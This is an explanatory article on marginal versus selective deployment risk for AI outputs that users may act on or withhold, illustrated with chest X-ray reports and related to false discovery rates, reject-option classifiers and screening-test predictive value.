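# Marginal and selective deployment risk: bounding the total or the average per deployed output

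## What is deployment risk, and what are its two versions?

Deployment risk is the expected harm from acting on a model's outputs when its users may decline to act on some of them. For example, a hospital can pass an AI-written X-ray report to the treating doctors, or set it aside and have a radiologist write one. Researchers call this selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option. Engineers were studying it in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters, and researchers now apply it to language models, drug screening and hospital planning.

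We can average the harm in two ways. Marginal deployment risk (MDR) is the average over all inputs, with a withheld output counted as zero harm. Selective deployment risk (SDR) is the average over only the outputs that people used. Bai and Jin (2026) use these terms in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* and give methods for keeping either risk below a chosen level. A hospital that promises an MDR below 5% promises less than one that promises an SDR below 5%, although both could truthfully advertise a "risk below 5%".

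### The X-ray case and its vocabulary

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) uses a model that generates reports from chest X-rays. Reports that look trustworthy go to doctors for clinical decisions, and human experts handle the remaining scans. *Deploying* an output means using it, and *abstaining* means withholding it and falling back on something else. The hospital has to choose before anyone knows whether the report is right. An expert's report on the same scan would show whether it is, but getting one for every scan would make the model unnecessary.

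The *loss*, written L, is the harm of deploying one output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues used a loss that is 1 if the model's report and the expert's report differ in their labels, and 0 otherwise. The labels come from CheXbert, a program that marks each of 14 findings in a report as present, absent, uncertain or unmentioned. Bai and Jin later used a graded loss on the same kind of data, a weighted sum of the findings that the model's report wrongly includes or leaves out, so that one error can count for less than several. In other applications, the loss might be the money a drug company wastes following up an inactive compound, or the squared error of a predicted length of stay in intensive care.

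The guarantee covers only the errors that the chosen loss measures. A report can agree with the expert's on all 14 labels and still describe a finding in a misleading way, and a bound on this loss would not cover that error. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) makes the same point about a hospital chatbot with an automatic checker for dosages and citations. The paper's bound covers what the checker flags, and harms outside the checker's scope need other safeguards.

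The *score* is a number computed for each input, without knowing the truth, to rank how risky deployment looks. A lower score means safer. For the X-ray reports, Bai and Jin extracted 12 numerical features that roughly track the model's uncertainty, and trained a random forest (an average over many decision trees) to predict the loss from them. They used this prediction as the score. Their guarantees hold for any score, but with a poor one the hospital deploys fewer reports.

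A *deployment rule* turns scores into decisions. For each input, the decision ψ (the Greek letter psi) is 1 for deploy and 0 for abstain. Under most rules, every report that scores at or below a threshold goes to the doctors. The *deployment rate* is the expected share of inputs with ψ = 1. Deployment risk should always be reported with the deployment rate, because a rule that never deploys anything has zero risk under both definitions.

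To choose the threshold, the hospital needs a *calibration set*, a collection of past inputs with known losses. To assess a threshold of 0.2, for example, it can add up the harm that would have come from deploying the reports for calibration scans that scored 0.2 or less. The data sets don't have to be large. In the X-ray experiment, Bai and Jin split 600 scans in each run, using 100 to tune the features, 200 to train the score, 100 for calibration, and 200 to stand in for new patients.

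This only works if the future resembles the past. The precise condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of the data does not depend on their order. If the calibration scans were shuffled together with a new scan, nothing in the data would help anyone pick out the new one. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable. Gui and colleagues note that calibration cases drawn without replacement from a fixed pool are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent of each other. Exchangeability may well fail if a hospital replaces its scanner after calibration.

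### The formulas

With these pieces in place, the marginal deployment risk of a new input is

MDR = E[L · ψ]

where E stands for the expected value. The product L · ψ equals the loss if the hospital deploys the report and zero if it abstains. To picture the expectation, imagine collecting a calibration set, receiving one new scan, applying the rule, writing down the product, and repeating the whole exercise many times; MDR is the long-run average of the numbers written down. When the loss is right-or-wrong, it is the probability that a scan comes in whose report is wrong *and* the hospital deploys that report.

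For a batch of m new inputs, Bai and Jin also define the total deployment risk,

TDR = E[L₁ψ₁ + L₂ψ₂ + … + Lₘψₘ]

which is the expected sum of the losses over all deployed outputs. Each input adds one MDR to the sum, so keeping MDR at or below a level α keeps TDR at or below α · m.

The selective deployment risk takes the same sum and divides it, inside the expectation, by the number of deployed outputs:

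SDR = E[ (L₁ψ₁ + … + Lₘψₘ) / max(1, ψ₁ + … + ψₘ) ]

The "max" prevents a division by zero and makes a batch with no deployments count as zero. SDR averages the loss over the reports that went to the doctors in each batch, then averages that figure over many batches. If the loss is 1 for a wrong report and 0 for a right one, SDR is the expected fraction of deployed reports that are wrong.

In a batch of ten scans, four of the model's reports score below the threshold and go to doctors, and one of the four is wrong. The other six reports are withheld and their scans go to a radiologist; two of those reports are also wrong. The total loss from deployment is 1. Dividing it by the ten inputs gives 0.1, this batch's contribution to MDR, and dividing it by the four deployed reports gives 0.25, its contribution to SDR. Neither figure counts the two errors among the withheld reports, which would be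 included in the model's error rate without abstention, 3 in 10.

The calculation is the same for a graded loss. If the four deployed reports had losses of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the total would be 0.8, the average over inputs 0.08 and the average over deployed reports 0.2.

The risks are averages over many draws, and one batch gives only one draw of each quantity. Suppose that in the next batch the hospital deploys eight reports out of ten, again with one wrong. The average over inputs is again 0.1, but the average among deployed reports is now 0.125, so the mean of the two batch averages is about 0.19. Pooling the batches gives two wrong reports among twelve deployed, or about 0.17. This pooled figure estimates the *risk given deployment*, E[L | ψ = 1], which is the expected loss of an output given that the hospital deployed it. The two figures differ because SDR averages the ratios from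 each batch, while risk given deployment is a ratio of averages. As batches grow, the share of deployed inputs stabilizes and SDR approaches risk given deployment. When each batch has only one input, SDR equals MDR.

### Where the two averages came from

The idea of averaging over all inputs came from pattern recognition. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, considered a machine that reads characters blurred by worn type or electrical noise and can reject some of them. He framed the design problem both as minimising the expected cost of the machine's decisions and as minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then used the trade-off between errors and rejections to describe how well such a system performs.

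Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, write out the cost version in modern notation. A prediction costs its loss and an abstention costs a fixed amount ε, so the expected cost is

E[L · ψ] + ε · (1 − deployment rate)

The left-hand term is MDR, so Bai and Jin's marginal risk is the error part of the old objective, without the penalty for abstaining. If the probabilities are known, the best rule is to abstain whenever the expected loss for an input is above ε. Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, study a special case from quantum physics, where an experimenter must tell two states apart or decline to answer. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and λ for declining. The experimenter should name the more likely state if its probability is at least 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.1 an answer requires 90% confidence. Their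 probabilities of a correct answer, an error and a rejection add up to 1, which confirms that this tradition measures error per input received. They also note that if declining has no penalty, refusing to answer every time becomes an optimal strategy.

The price ε is often hard to set because the harm a missed finding does to a patient and the cost of a radiologist's hour to a hospital are not in the same units. Franc and colleagues credit Pietraszek (2005) with a formulation that avoids the price by capping the average loss among accepted predictions and accepting as many as possible under that cap. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out definitions that later work adopted. Their classifier has a selection function g, which gives the probability of accepting each input. "Coverage" is the expected value of g, which is the deployment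 rate. "Risk" is the expected value of loss times g, divided by the coverage. When g is always 0 or 1, the numerator is MDR and the whole expression is risk given deployment.

The two averages came from different design problems, one that penalizes abstention and one that limits errors among accepted inputs. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems can be solved by the same kind of rule, with different thresholds. The rule accepts inputs whose expected loss is below the threshold, rejects those above it, and if necessary decides at random for inputs exactly on it.

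Statisticians had meanwhile arrived at the same pair through hypothesis testing. Suppose a scientist tests m hypotheses and rejects R of them, claiming each rejection as a discovery, and V of those rejections are mistakes (type-I errors). Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, compared several error rates, including the per-comparison error rate and the false discovery rate (FDR), which they introduced. The per-comparison error rate is E(V/m), the expected proportion of tests that produce mistaken rejections. The FDR is E(V/R), the expected proportion of discoveries that are mistaken, where V/R is set to zero if there are no discoveries. They argued that a mistaken rejection matters less when more hypotheses are rejected alongside it. One of their examples was screening chemicals for drug development, where too high a proportion of false leads would burden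 the follow-up work.

Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons from a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. Nine of the p-values fall below 0.05, so testing each comparison separately, which holds the per-comparison rate at 5%, yields nine discoveries. Their procedure, which holds the FDR at 5%, yields four. The Bonferroni correction, which bounds the chance of making even one mistake, yields three and loses the finding that one treatment reduced deaths. Testing separately at 5% allows up to 0.75 false discoveries on average, which is a small share of the 15 comparisons but could be a sizeable share of the nine discoveries.

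In the X-ray example, each hypothesis is "this report is bad", and rejecting it means deploying the report. A mistaken rejection therefore means deploying a bad report. For a right-or-wrong loss, E(V/m) is the MDR and E(V/R) is the SDR. Gui and colleagues stated their guarantee for radiology reports as a bound on the FDR, and Bai and Jin extended it from right-or-wrong losses to graded ones.

MDR is only partly analogous to the type-I error rate. In a textbook test, the hypothesis is either true or false, and the type-I error rate is the probability of rejecting it *if it is true*. Whether the next report is bad is random, and MDR is the probability that the report is both bad and deployed. If 3% of a model's reports are bad, a hospital that deploys every report has an MDR of 3%, even though it catches none of the bad ones.

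### The names in different papers

The most confusing term is "marginal", which has several meanings. Bai and Jin use "marginal risk" for a risk that counts abstentions as zeros. Khosravi and Huo call a statistic marginal when it counts the error from every round, whether or not the operator released the output, which gives the model's ordinary error rate without abstention. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses the clearer term "non-selective" for the same quantity. In the ten-report batch, the first definition gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.3. In conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a calibration set to attach guarantees to any model's predictions, a "marginal" guarantee holds on average over inputs rather than for each kind of input separately. A bound on SDR is also marginal in this sense. The statistical literature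 also has a "marginal FDR", which Bai and Jin group with risk given deployment. A sentence like "the marginal risk is below 5%" therefore means little without the formula.

Marginal deployment risk (MDR) is also called "generalized risk." Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) use this name in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* for the sum of a classifier's losses on accepted test cases divided by the total number of test cases, which is MDR measured on a data set. They wanted it for benchmarking, where a researcher compares systems across many thresholds at once and needs to measure the chance of a "silent" failure, an error the system lets through, for any input that might arrive.

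"Selective risk" is the more consistent term. It usually means risk given deployment, either in the population or as measured on test data, and seldom means SDR in the exact sense of an expected batch average. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate* calls risk given deployment "selected risk", and *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses "conditional risk" for risk on accepted samples. Khosravi and Huo instead bound the fraction of errors among the outputs released so far on a single stream, without averaging over hypothetical repetitions.

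| Quantity | Formula | In the ten-report batch | Names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss with no abstention | E[L] | 0.3 | "non-selective" expected loss (*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*); "marginal" risk (Khosravi and Huo); overall risk (Traub and colleagues) |
| Marginal deployment risk | E[L · ψ] | 0.1 | MDR (Bai and Jin); generalized risk, as measured on data (Traub and colleagues); error probability (Combes and Ferrie); per-comparison error rate (Benjamini and Hochberg) |
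| Total deployment risk | E[sum of L · ψ] | 1 | TDR (Bai and Jin) |
| Selective deployment risk | E[sum of L · ψ / max(1, number deployed)] | 0.25 | SDR (Bai and Jin); false discovery rate, for right-or-wrong losses (Benjamini and Hochberg; Gui and colleagues) |
| Risk given deployment | E[L · ψ] / E[ψ] | 0.25 | risk (El-Yaniv and Wiener); selective risk (Franc and colleagues; Traub and colleagues, as measured on data); selected risk (*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*); conditional risk (*Selective Conformal Risk Control*) |
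| Deployment rate | E[ψ] | 0.4 | coverage (El-Yaniv and Wiener; Franc and colleagues; Traub and colleagues); acceptance probability (Combes and Ferrie) |

These papers also differ in some smaller terms and conventions that can confuse readers. "Coverage" is the deployment rate in selective prediction, but in conformal prediction it is the probability that a set of candidate answers contains the true one. "Conditional risk" in Franc and colleagues and in Combes and Ferrie is the expected loss given the particular input, which is much more specific than the expected loss given that the hospital deployed. Bai and Jin use "risk" for the loss of a single output as well as for the averages. The scores in Gui and colleagues and in Traub and colleagues have the opposite direction, with high values marking the outputs to trust.

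## Why can one risk be low while the other is high?

A deployment rule can have a low marginal deployment risk (MDR) because the outputs it deploys are good or because it deploys very few. Risk given deployment is low only if the deployed outputs are good. A rule that rarely deploys can therefore have a low MDR even if most of the outputs it deploys are wrong.

### The identity that links them

Abstentions contribute zero to E[L · ψ], so all of the MDR comes from deployed inputs. These make up a share E[ψ] of all inputs, and their average loss is E[L | ψ = 1]. Multiplying the two gives

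MDR = E[ψ] · E[L | ψ = 1] = deployment rate × risk given deployment

In the ten-report batch, the hospital deployed 0.4 of the reports and 0.25 of those were wrong, so the marginal risk was 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. For right-or-wrong losses, the identity is the definition of conditional probability. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) uses it in this form for language models that answer questions.

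### A bound on SDR also bounds MDR

Suppose the hospital receives m scans and deploys R of the model's reports. Since R cannot be larger than m,

(L₁ψ₁ + … + Lₘψₘ) / m ≤ (L₁ψ₁ + … + Lₘψₘ) / max(1, R)

This inequality holds for every batch, including one with no deployments, where both sides are zero, so it also holds on average over many batches. The left side's expected value is the average MDR of the m inputs, and the right side's is the SDR. If SDR is at most α, the average MDR is too. With exchangeable inputs and a rule that treats them all alike, every input has the same MDR, so the bound applies to each one.

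By the same inequality, the per-comparison error rate of a set of hypothesis tests is at most its false discovery rate (FDR). *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Microarray Experiments* (Dudoit, Shaffer and Boldrick, 2003) compares the two rates for independent tests, each run at the 5% level. If none of the tested effects is real, the per-comparison rate is 5% however many tests there are. The FDR is then the chance of making any discovery, because every discovery is false. For 100 tests, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. As the share of real effects rises, the FDR falls towards the per-comparison rate.

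### A bound on MDR does not bound SDR

Dividing the identity by the deployment rate shows how much an MDR bound leaves open:

risk given deployment ≤ α / deployment rate

With α = 5%, if a hospital deploys half of the reports, 10% of the deployed reports could be wrong. If it deploys a tenth, half of them could be wrong. At a deployment rate of 5%, the limit on the average loss per deployed output is 1, the maximum possible loss, so every deployed output could be wrong. For example, with 1,000 inputs, a rule could deploy 50 outputs that are all wrong and still have an MDR of 50/1,000 = 5%, even though the average loss among its deployed outputs would be 1.

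A score would have to rank outputs backwards to select 50 wrong ones and no right ones. That is unlikely, but the MDR guarantee allows it because the guarantee holds for any score. An uninformative score is a more realistic worry. If half of a model's outputs are wrong and the score is pure noise, a rule that deploys 100 outputs from 1,000 inputs will deploy 50 wrong ones on average. This meets the 5% MDR target, even though half of the reports that reach the doctors would be wrong. No threshold on such a score gets the risk given deployment below 50%, so with enough data a rule with a 5% SDR target would deploy nothing.

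Something similar can happen with conformal prediction sets. Suppose a method outputs a set of labels that contains the true label for 90% of inputs, and a laboratory acts on the set when it has exactly one label and defers otherwise. A wrong single label is a miss, so the laboratory's MDR is at most 10%. But if only 20% of inputs get a single label, up to half of those labels could be wrong. Zwart (2026) points out in *Conformal Tradeoffs* that two rules with identical coverage can differ in how often they commit to an answer and how often those answers are wrong. He recommends measuring both on a separate set of labelled cases after fixing the thresholds.

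### Abstentions add to the error allowance

Wang and colleagues rewrite the limit on risk given deployment without the division. Putting the MDR limit in the same form makes the difference easier to see:

Risk given deployment at most α: E[L · ψ − α · ψ] ≤ 0

MDR at most α: E[L · ψ − α] ≤ 0

The selective limit allows α errors per deployed report, while the marginal limit allows α errors per input received, whether or not the hospital deploys the resulting report. Under the marginal limit, withheld reports therefore add to the number of errors allowed among the deployed ones. At α = 5%, 20 withheld reports allow one more wrong report among those deployed.

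### One model under both rules

In a simple example, a model's chance of error is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across inputs. Of 1,000 inputs, about 10 have an error chance between 0 and 1%, about 10 between 1% and 2%, and so on. The score s equals this chance, and there are enough data to ignore sampling error. Setting the threshold at t then deploys a share t of the inputs.

The MDR rule uses the highest threshold that keeps the MDR at or below α, and the SDR rule uses the highest threshold that keeps the risk given deployment at or below α. Bai and Jin proved that their procedures' thresholds approach these two values as the amount of data grows, if the SDR procedure's tuning parameter is set just below α.

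For the MDR rule, adding up the error chances of everything below the threshold gives

MDR = ∫₀ᵗ s ds = t²/2

Setting t²/2 = 0.05 gives t = √0.1 ≈ 0.316. The rule deploys about 316 of the 1,000 outputs, with 50 expected errors, so 15.8% of the deployed outputs are wrong.

For the SDR rule, the same integral is divided by the share deployed:

risk given deployment = (1/t) · ∫₀ᵗ s ds = t/2

Setting t/2 = 0.05 gives t = 0.1. This rule deploys 100 outputs with 5 expected errors, which is 5% of the deployed outputs. Its MDR is 0.5%, a tenth of the target.

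The 216 outputs that only the MDR rule deploys account for 45 of its 50 errors, so about 21% of these outputs are wrong. The rule can still deploy them because withheld outputs also raise its error allowance. The 316 outputs it deploys add 15.8 errors to the allowance, and the 684 it withholds add the other 34.2.

The gap depends on the target:

| Target α | MDR rule: deployed per 1,000 | Expected errors | Risk given deployment | SDR rule: deployed per 1,000 | Expected errors |
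|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 141 | 10 | 7.1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 316 | 50 | 15.8% | 100 | 5 |
| 20% | 632 | 200 | 31.6% | 400 | 80 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |

In this model, a stricter MDR target lowers the error rate among deployed outputs, but less than proportionally. Lowering the target α from 5% to 1% divides that error rate by only about 2.2. At a 1% target, the error rate among deployed outputs is still seven times the target.

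### When the rules agree

In the last row of the table, the model's overall error rate of 50% is within the target, so both rules deploy every output. The same happens for any model whose overall expected loss is at most α. The deployment rate is then 1, so the two risks are equal by the identity.

If the overall loss is above α, the hospital has to abstain on some inputs. An MDR rule that uses its whole allowance then has a risk given deployment of α divided by the share of inputs it deploys, which is more than α. The excess can be small. For example, if error probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 20%, the overall error rate would be 10%. At α = 5%, the MDR rule would deploy 707 of 1,000 outputs, with 7.1% of them wrong, while the SDR rule would deploy 500. The rules differ most when good outputs are rare or cannot be identified from the score, because the MDR rule then uses up its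 allowance on a small number of bad outputs.

A hospital can also limit the gap by requiring a minimum deployment rate. The risk given deployment equals the MDR divided by the deployment rate, so it is at most 5% if the MDR is at most 2% and the deployment rate is at least 40%. The method in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* also sets a minimum deployment rate, but it bounds the ratio directly. The ratio is harder to bound than an ordinary average because its denominator, the share deployed, is also uncertain.

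The effect of a low deployment rate also matters when researchers compare systems. Suppose the most trusted output among 1,000 test cases is wrong. At a threshold that accepts only this output, the selective risk is 100%, while the MDR measured on the data is 0.1%. Traub and colleagues argue that a common benchmark, which averages the selective risk over all thresholds, gives too much weight to errors in the most trusted outputs. When they averaged the measured MDR instead, the ranking of 13 confidence-scoring methods changed substantially on five of six data sets.

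### Low SDR with high risk given deployment

SDR can also be low while risk given deployment is high, if most batches have no deployments. Benjamini and Hochberg write the FDR as a product:

FDR = P(R > 0) · E(V/R | R > 0)

The first factor is the chance of making any discovery, and the second is the expected share of false ones when there are any discoveries. If a model's reports are all wrong, the share of wrong reports is 1 whenever the hospital deploys any, whatever the threshold. But if the hospital deploys reports in only one batch out of twenty, the SDR is 5%, because the other nineteen batches count as zero.

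Benjamini and Hochberg chose to control the FDR rather than the expected proportion of false discoveries given at least one discovery, because no procedure can keep the latter below 1 when every hypothesis is null. The two are nearly equal in large batches, where making no discoveries is very unlikely.

### The parallel with medical tests

Doctors face the same problem in screening. A test's *specificity* is the share of people without a condition who test negative. Its *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct. A test can have high specificity but a low PPV.

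*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) gives an example with numbers close to those of a rapid test for mild cognitive impairment. The test gives a negative result for 95% of people without the condition and a positive result for 80% of people with it. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the condition, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 495 also test positive, so 86% of the 575 positive results are wrong.

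To compare this with deployment, treat a positive result as a deployed output and a person without the condition as an output that the hospital should have withheld. The same 495 errors give three different rates:

- Divided by the 9,900 people without the condition, they give 5%, which is 1 − specificity.
- Divided by all 10,000 people screened, they give 4.95%, which is the MDR.
- Divided by the 575 positive results, they give 86%, which is 1 − PPV and the risk given deployment.

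The first two rates are close here only because almost everyone is healthy. In general, MDR equals (1 − specificity) times the share of people without the condition. If 90% of the 10,000 people had the condition, there would be 50 false positives among the 1,000 who did not, and the MDR would be 0.5%. MDR cannot exceed 1 − specificity, so a test with 95% specificity has an MDR of at most 5%, although its PPV could take almost any value.

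### False findings in science

Colquhoun applies the same arithmetic to significance tests. Suppose researchers test 1,000 candidate drugs at the 5% level, 100 of the drugs work, and the tests detect 80% of those. The researchers get 80 true discoveries and 45 false ones, so 36% of the discoveries are false. If half of the drugs worked, only about 6% of the discoveries would be false. In deployment terms, the MDR is 4.5% in the first case and 2.5% in the second.

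Many researchers mistakenly assume that a 5% significance level means about 5% of their discoveries are false. In *Genomics, Prior Probability, and Statistical Tests of Multiple Hypotheses*, Manly, Nettleton and Hwang suggest that this mistake often does little harm because scientists tend to choose experiments that are fairly likely to work, and for those a low type-I error rate does imply a low share of false discoveries. In large genetic screens, real effects are rare, so the same error rate can produce a high share of false discoveries. As a rough rule, they say the significance level must be below about a fifth of the share of real effects to keep false discoveries under 20%.

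The best-known version of the argument comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Let R now stand for the number of real relationships tested in a field for each one that is not real. Let α be the significance level and 1 − β the power, which is the chance of detecting a real relationship. For each unreal relationship tested, researchers expect α false findings and (1 − β)R true ones, so

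PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

A finding is more likely to be true than false only if (1 − β)R is greater than α, where 1 − β is the study's power, R is the ratio of real links to absent ones among those tested, and α is the significance level. Ioannidis considers a study that tests 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, of which about ten have a real link. With 60% power and a 5% significance level, the study would find about six of the real links, along with about 5,000 false ones. Only about 0.12% of its findings would be true, even though only about 5% of its tests would produce false findings. Bai and Jin cite Ioannidis when they compare choosing between MDR and SDR to choosing between the type-I error rate and the FDR.

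Critics have disputed whether most published findings are false. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but object that Ioannidis's model severely limits how much evidence any study can provide, which makes the proof partly circular. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* questions Colquhoun's assumption that only 10% of tested hypotheses are true. If about 55% are true, the share of false discoveries falls to 5% with the same power and significance level.

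These objections concern the formula's assumptions and don't affect the difference between the two rates. The share of true hypotheses in a field is hard to know, but a hospital can estimate its own error rates from its calibration set.

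## How does each risk relate to total harm?

Multiplying a rate by the number of cases it covers gives the amount of harm. An MDR limit therefore caps the expected total harm in proportion to the number of inputs received, however many outputs the hospital deploys. Under an SDR limit, the total harm allowed is roughly proportional to the number of outputs deployed, but this approximation can fail badly when that number varies between batches.

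### The total under each limit

An MDR limit of α keeps the total deployment risk (TDR) of m inputs at or below α · m. This holds even if the losses depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. The bound does not depend on the number of deployed outputs. With 10,000 scans a month and α = 0.1%, a hospital should expect at most 10 wrong reports a month to reach doctors, whether it deploys 9,000 reports or 50.

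With a steady number of deployments, an SDR limit of 0.1% would allow a total of about 9 wrong reports a month in the first case and 0.05 a month, or one every 20 months, in the second. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives a similar example from genetics, in which a screen returns 400 genes at an FDR of 5%, so about 20 of them may be false on average.

A better score therefore affects the two totals differently. Suppose an improvement lets a hospital with a 5% SDR limit deploy 600 of every 1,000 reports instead of 100. The number of wrong reports allowed rises from 5 to 30, although each deployed report is as reliable as before. Under a 5% MDR limit, the maximum stays at 50.

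The loss can also measure workload. Bai and Jin describe a model that ranks K possible diagnoses, with doctors running confirmatory tests down the list until they reach the right one. The loss is the share of the list they test. With 20 diagnoses, 100 patients and α = 0.1, the MDR limit allows 200 tests in total. Doctors could run all 200 on ten deployed patients, at 20 tests each. An SDR limit at the same α allows an average of two tests per deployed patient.

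In hypothesis testing, the expected number of false rejections is called the *per-family error rate*. It is the TDR for a right-or-wrong loss and, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1. Gordon, Glazko and colleagues (2007), in *Control of the mean number of false discoveries*, trace it to Tukey in 1953 and note that it equals the per-comparison error rate times the number of tests. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) compares it with the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false rejection. In the earlier example of 100 independent tests with no real effects, the familywise error rate is close to 1 and the per-family error rate is 5.

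The familywise rate is a poor measure of the amount of harm once some error is almost certain. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) recommends the per-family rate for keeping the number of false positives low, and the familywise rate if errors after the first matter less. The per-family rate would normally suit a hospital, since a second wrong report can harm a second patient.

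### Working back from a monthly budget

If a hospital can tolerate B expected errors among m inputs, it needs α = B/m. To limit expected errors to 10 a month, it needs α = 0.001 at 10,000 monthly inputs and α = 0.00001 at 1,000,000. If it kept α at 0.001 while its inputs grew a hundredfold, the limit on expected errors would grow from 10 to 1,000.

A smaller α requires a larger calibration set. The standard marginal rule treats the new input's unknown loss as 1, the worst case, and averages it with the losses of the n calibration cases. Its risk estimate is therefore at least 1/(n + 1), so it can deploy outputs only if α is at least 1/(n + 1).

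| Inputs a month | α for 10 expected errors | Smallest usable calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 9,999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 99,999 |

In general, n must be at least m/B − 1, so a budget of 10 errors requires about one labelled case for every ten monthly inputs. The hospital can reuse these cases in later months if new scans still resemble them. But the minimum only makes deployment possible. At that size, the rule deploys a report only if it scores lower than every calibration case with a loss above zero, so a single error with a very low score could stop nearly all deployment. To allow for nine such errors below the threshold, the hospital would need ten times as many cases.

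### Why an SDR limit does not fix the total

For the SDR, multiplying α by the expected number of deployed outputs can underestimate the total harm. Suppose half of all batches deploy one harmless output, and the other half deploy 100 outputs with an average loss of 0.1. The SDR is the mean of 0 and 0.1, or 0.05. The expected number of deployed outputs is 50.5, so with α = 0.05 the estimated total is 0.05 × 50.5, or about 2.5. The actual expected total is 5, because half of the batches have a total loss of 10 and the other half have none.

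Dividing 5 by 50.5 gives a *pooled ratio* of 9.9%, the expected total loss per expected deployed output. If R is the number deployed in a batch and Q is their average loss, then

TDR = E[R · Q] = SDR · E[R] + Cov(R, Q)

The covariance is positive if larger deployments tend to have higher average losses and negative if they are safer. In the example, it is positive and adds about 2.5. If instead the single outputs had a loss of 0.1 and the groups of 100 were harmless, the SDR would still be 5%, but the pooled ratio would be only 0.1%.

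The worst case is much higher than 9.9%. If the model whose reports are all wrong is deployed in only one batch out of twenty, it has an SDR of 5% but a pooled ratio of 100%. If the hospital deploys all m outputs in that batch, the expected total is 0.05 · m per batch, which is also the maximum under a 5% MDR limit. Without further assumptions, an SDR limit gives no better guarantee on the total than an MDR limit at the same α, although in practice the total is usually much lower.

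For a right-or-wrong loss, the pooled ratio is the *marginal FDR*, E[V]/E[R], where V is the number of false discoveries. It equals the risk given deployment when inputs are exchangeable and the rule treats them alike. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) calls it "not very interesting for itself" and attributes its popularity to mathematical convenience. That seems too dismissive if the concern is total harm, because keeping the pooled ratio at or below α keeps the expected total at or below α times the expected number deployed. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) makes a stronger objection, which is that a ratio of two averages does not describe the share of errors in any actual set of discoveries. Its simulations show that controlling the marginal FDR does not keep the FDR at a similar level.

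Another advantage of the pooled ratio is that a bound that holds for each batch also holds for the batches combined. If a hospital's expected errors are at most α times its expected deployments in January and again in February, the same is true of the two months together. Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* that the FDR lacks this property. They split 3,000 hypotheses into batches of 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on each batch at 5%, and the FDR over all 3,000 could be far above 5%.

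Even if the false discovery rate (FDR) is low in each batch of tests, it can be high across all batches combined. Suppose there are 300 batches of ten independent tests and no real effects. The procedure makes a discovery in about 5% of the batches, so each batch has an FDR of 5%. About 15 batches will contain discoveries, all of them false. The combined list will almost certainly be non-empty, so its FDR is nearly 100%. To prevent this, Zrnic and colleagues adjust the level for each new batch according to the discoveries in earlier ones.

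The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not always control the pooled ratio, even within a single batch. It relaxes its p-value cut-off as the number of rejections grows, so false discoveries tend to occur in batches with many discoveries. For independent p-values, Zrnic and colleagues proved that the pooled ratio is at most α · max(1, δ). Each true null hypothesis has a ratio of the expected number of discoveries when it is rejected to the expected number when it is not, and δ is the largest of these ratios. If false rejections come with twice as many discoveries, the bound is 2α. In very large batches, one rejection hardly changes the total, so the problem disappears.

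### Expected and realised totals

When the expected total is 10 errors a month, the actual count can still vary from month to month. If errors are rare and independent, the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 3, and the chance of more than 20 errors is below 0.2%. But the hospital would have the same expected total if it had no errors in 99 months out of 100 and 1,000 in the other.

Even weak correlation makes a large difference. If m inputs each have a probability p of producing a deployed error, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then

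variance of the total = m · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With 10,000 inputs, p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, the expected total is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 32 instead of 3.

Gordon and colleagues measured a similar effect in simulated gene-expression data for 1,255 genes, 125 of which truly differed between two groups. When they gave every pair of genes a correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation of the number of discoveries became about five times larger. *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion* (2021) describes "burstiness", in which false discoveries occur many at a time. This happens when many tests across the whole data set are strongly correlated, and it is worse when real effects are rare. Strong correlation only between neighbouring tests matters much less, because its effect averages out as the number of tests grows.

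When a large share of a large batch is selected, the actual share of errors is usually close to the expected share. According to *On the Benjamini–Hochberg method*, rejecting about a tenth of a large set of hypotheses makes the actual share of false rejections practically equal to the false discovery rate (FDR). This is no longer assured when correlation is strong and widespread. According to *FDR control with adaptive procedures and FDR monotonicity* (2009), the average can meet its limit while a large percentage of individual data sets have many false rejections.

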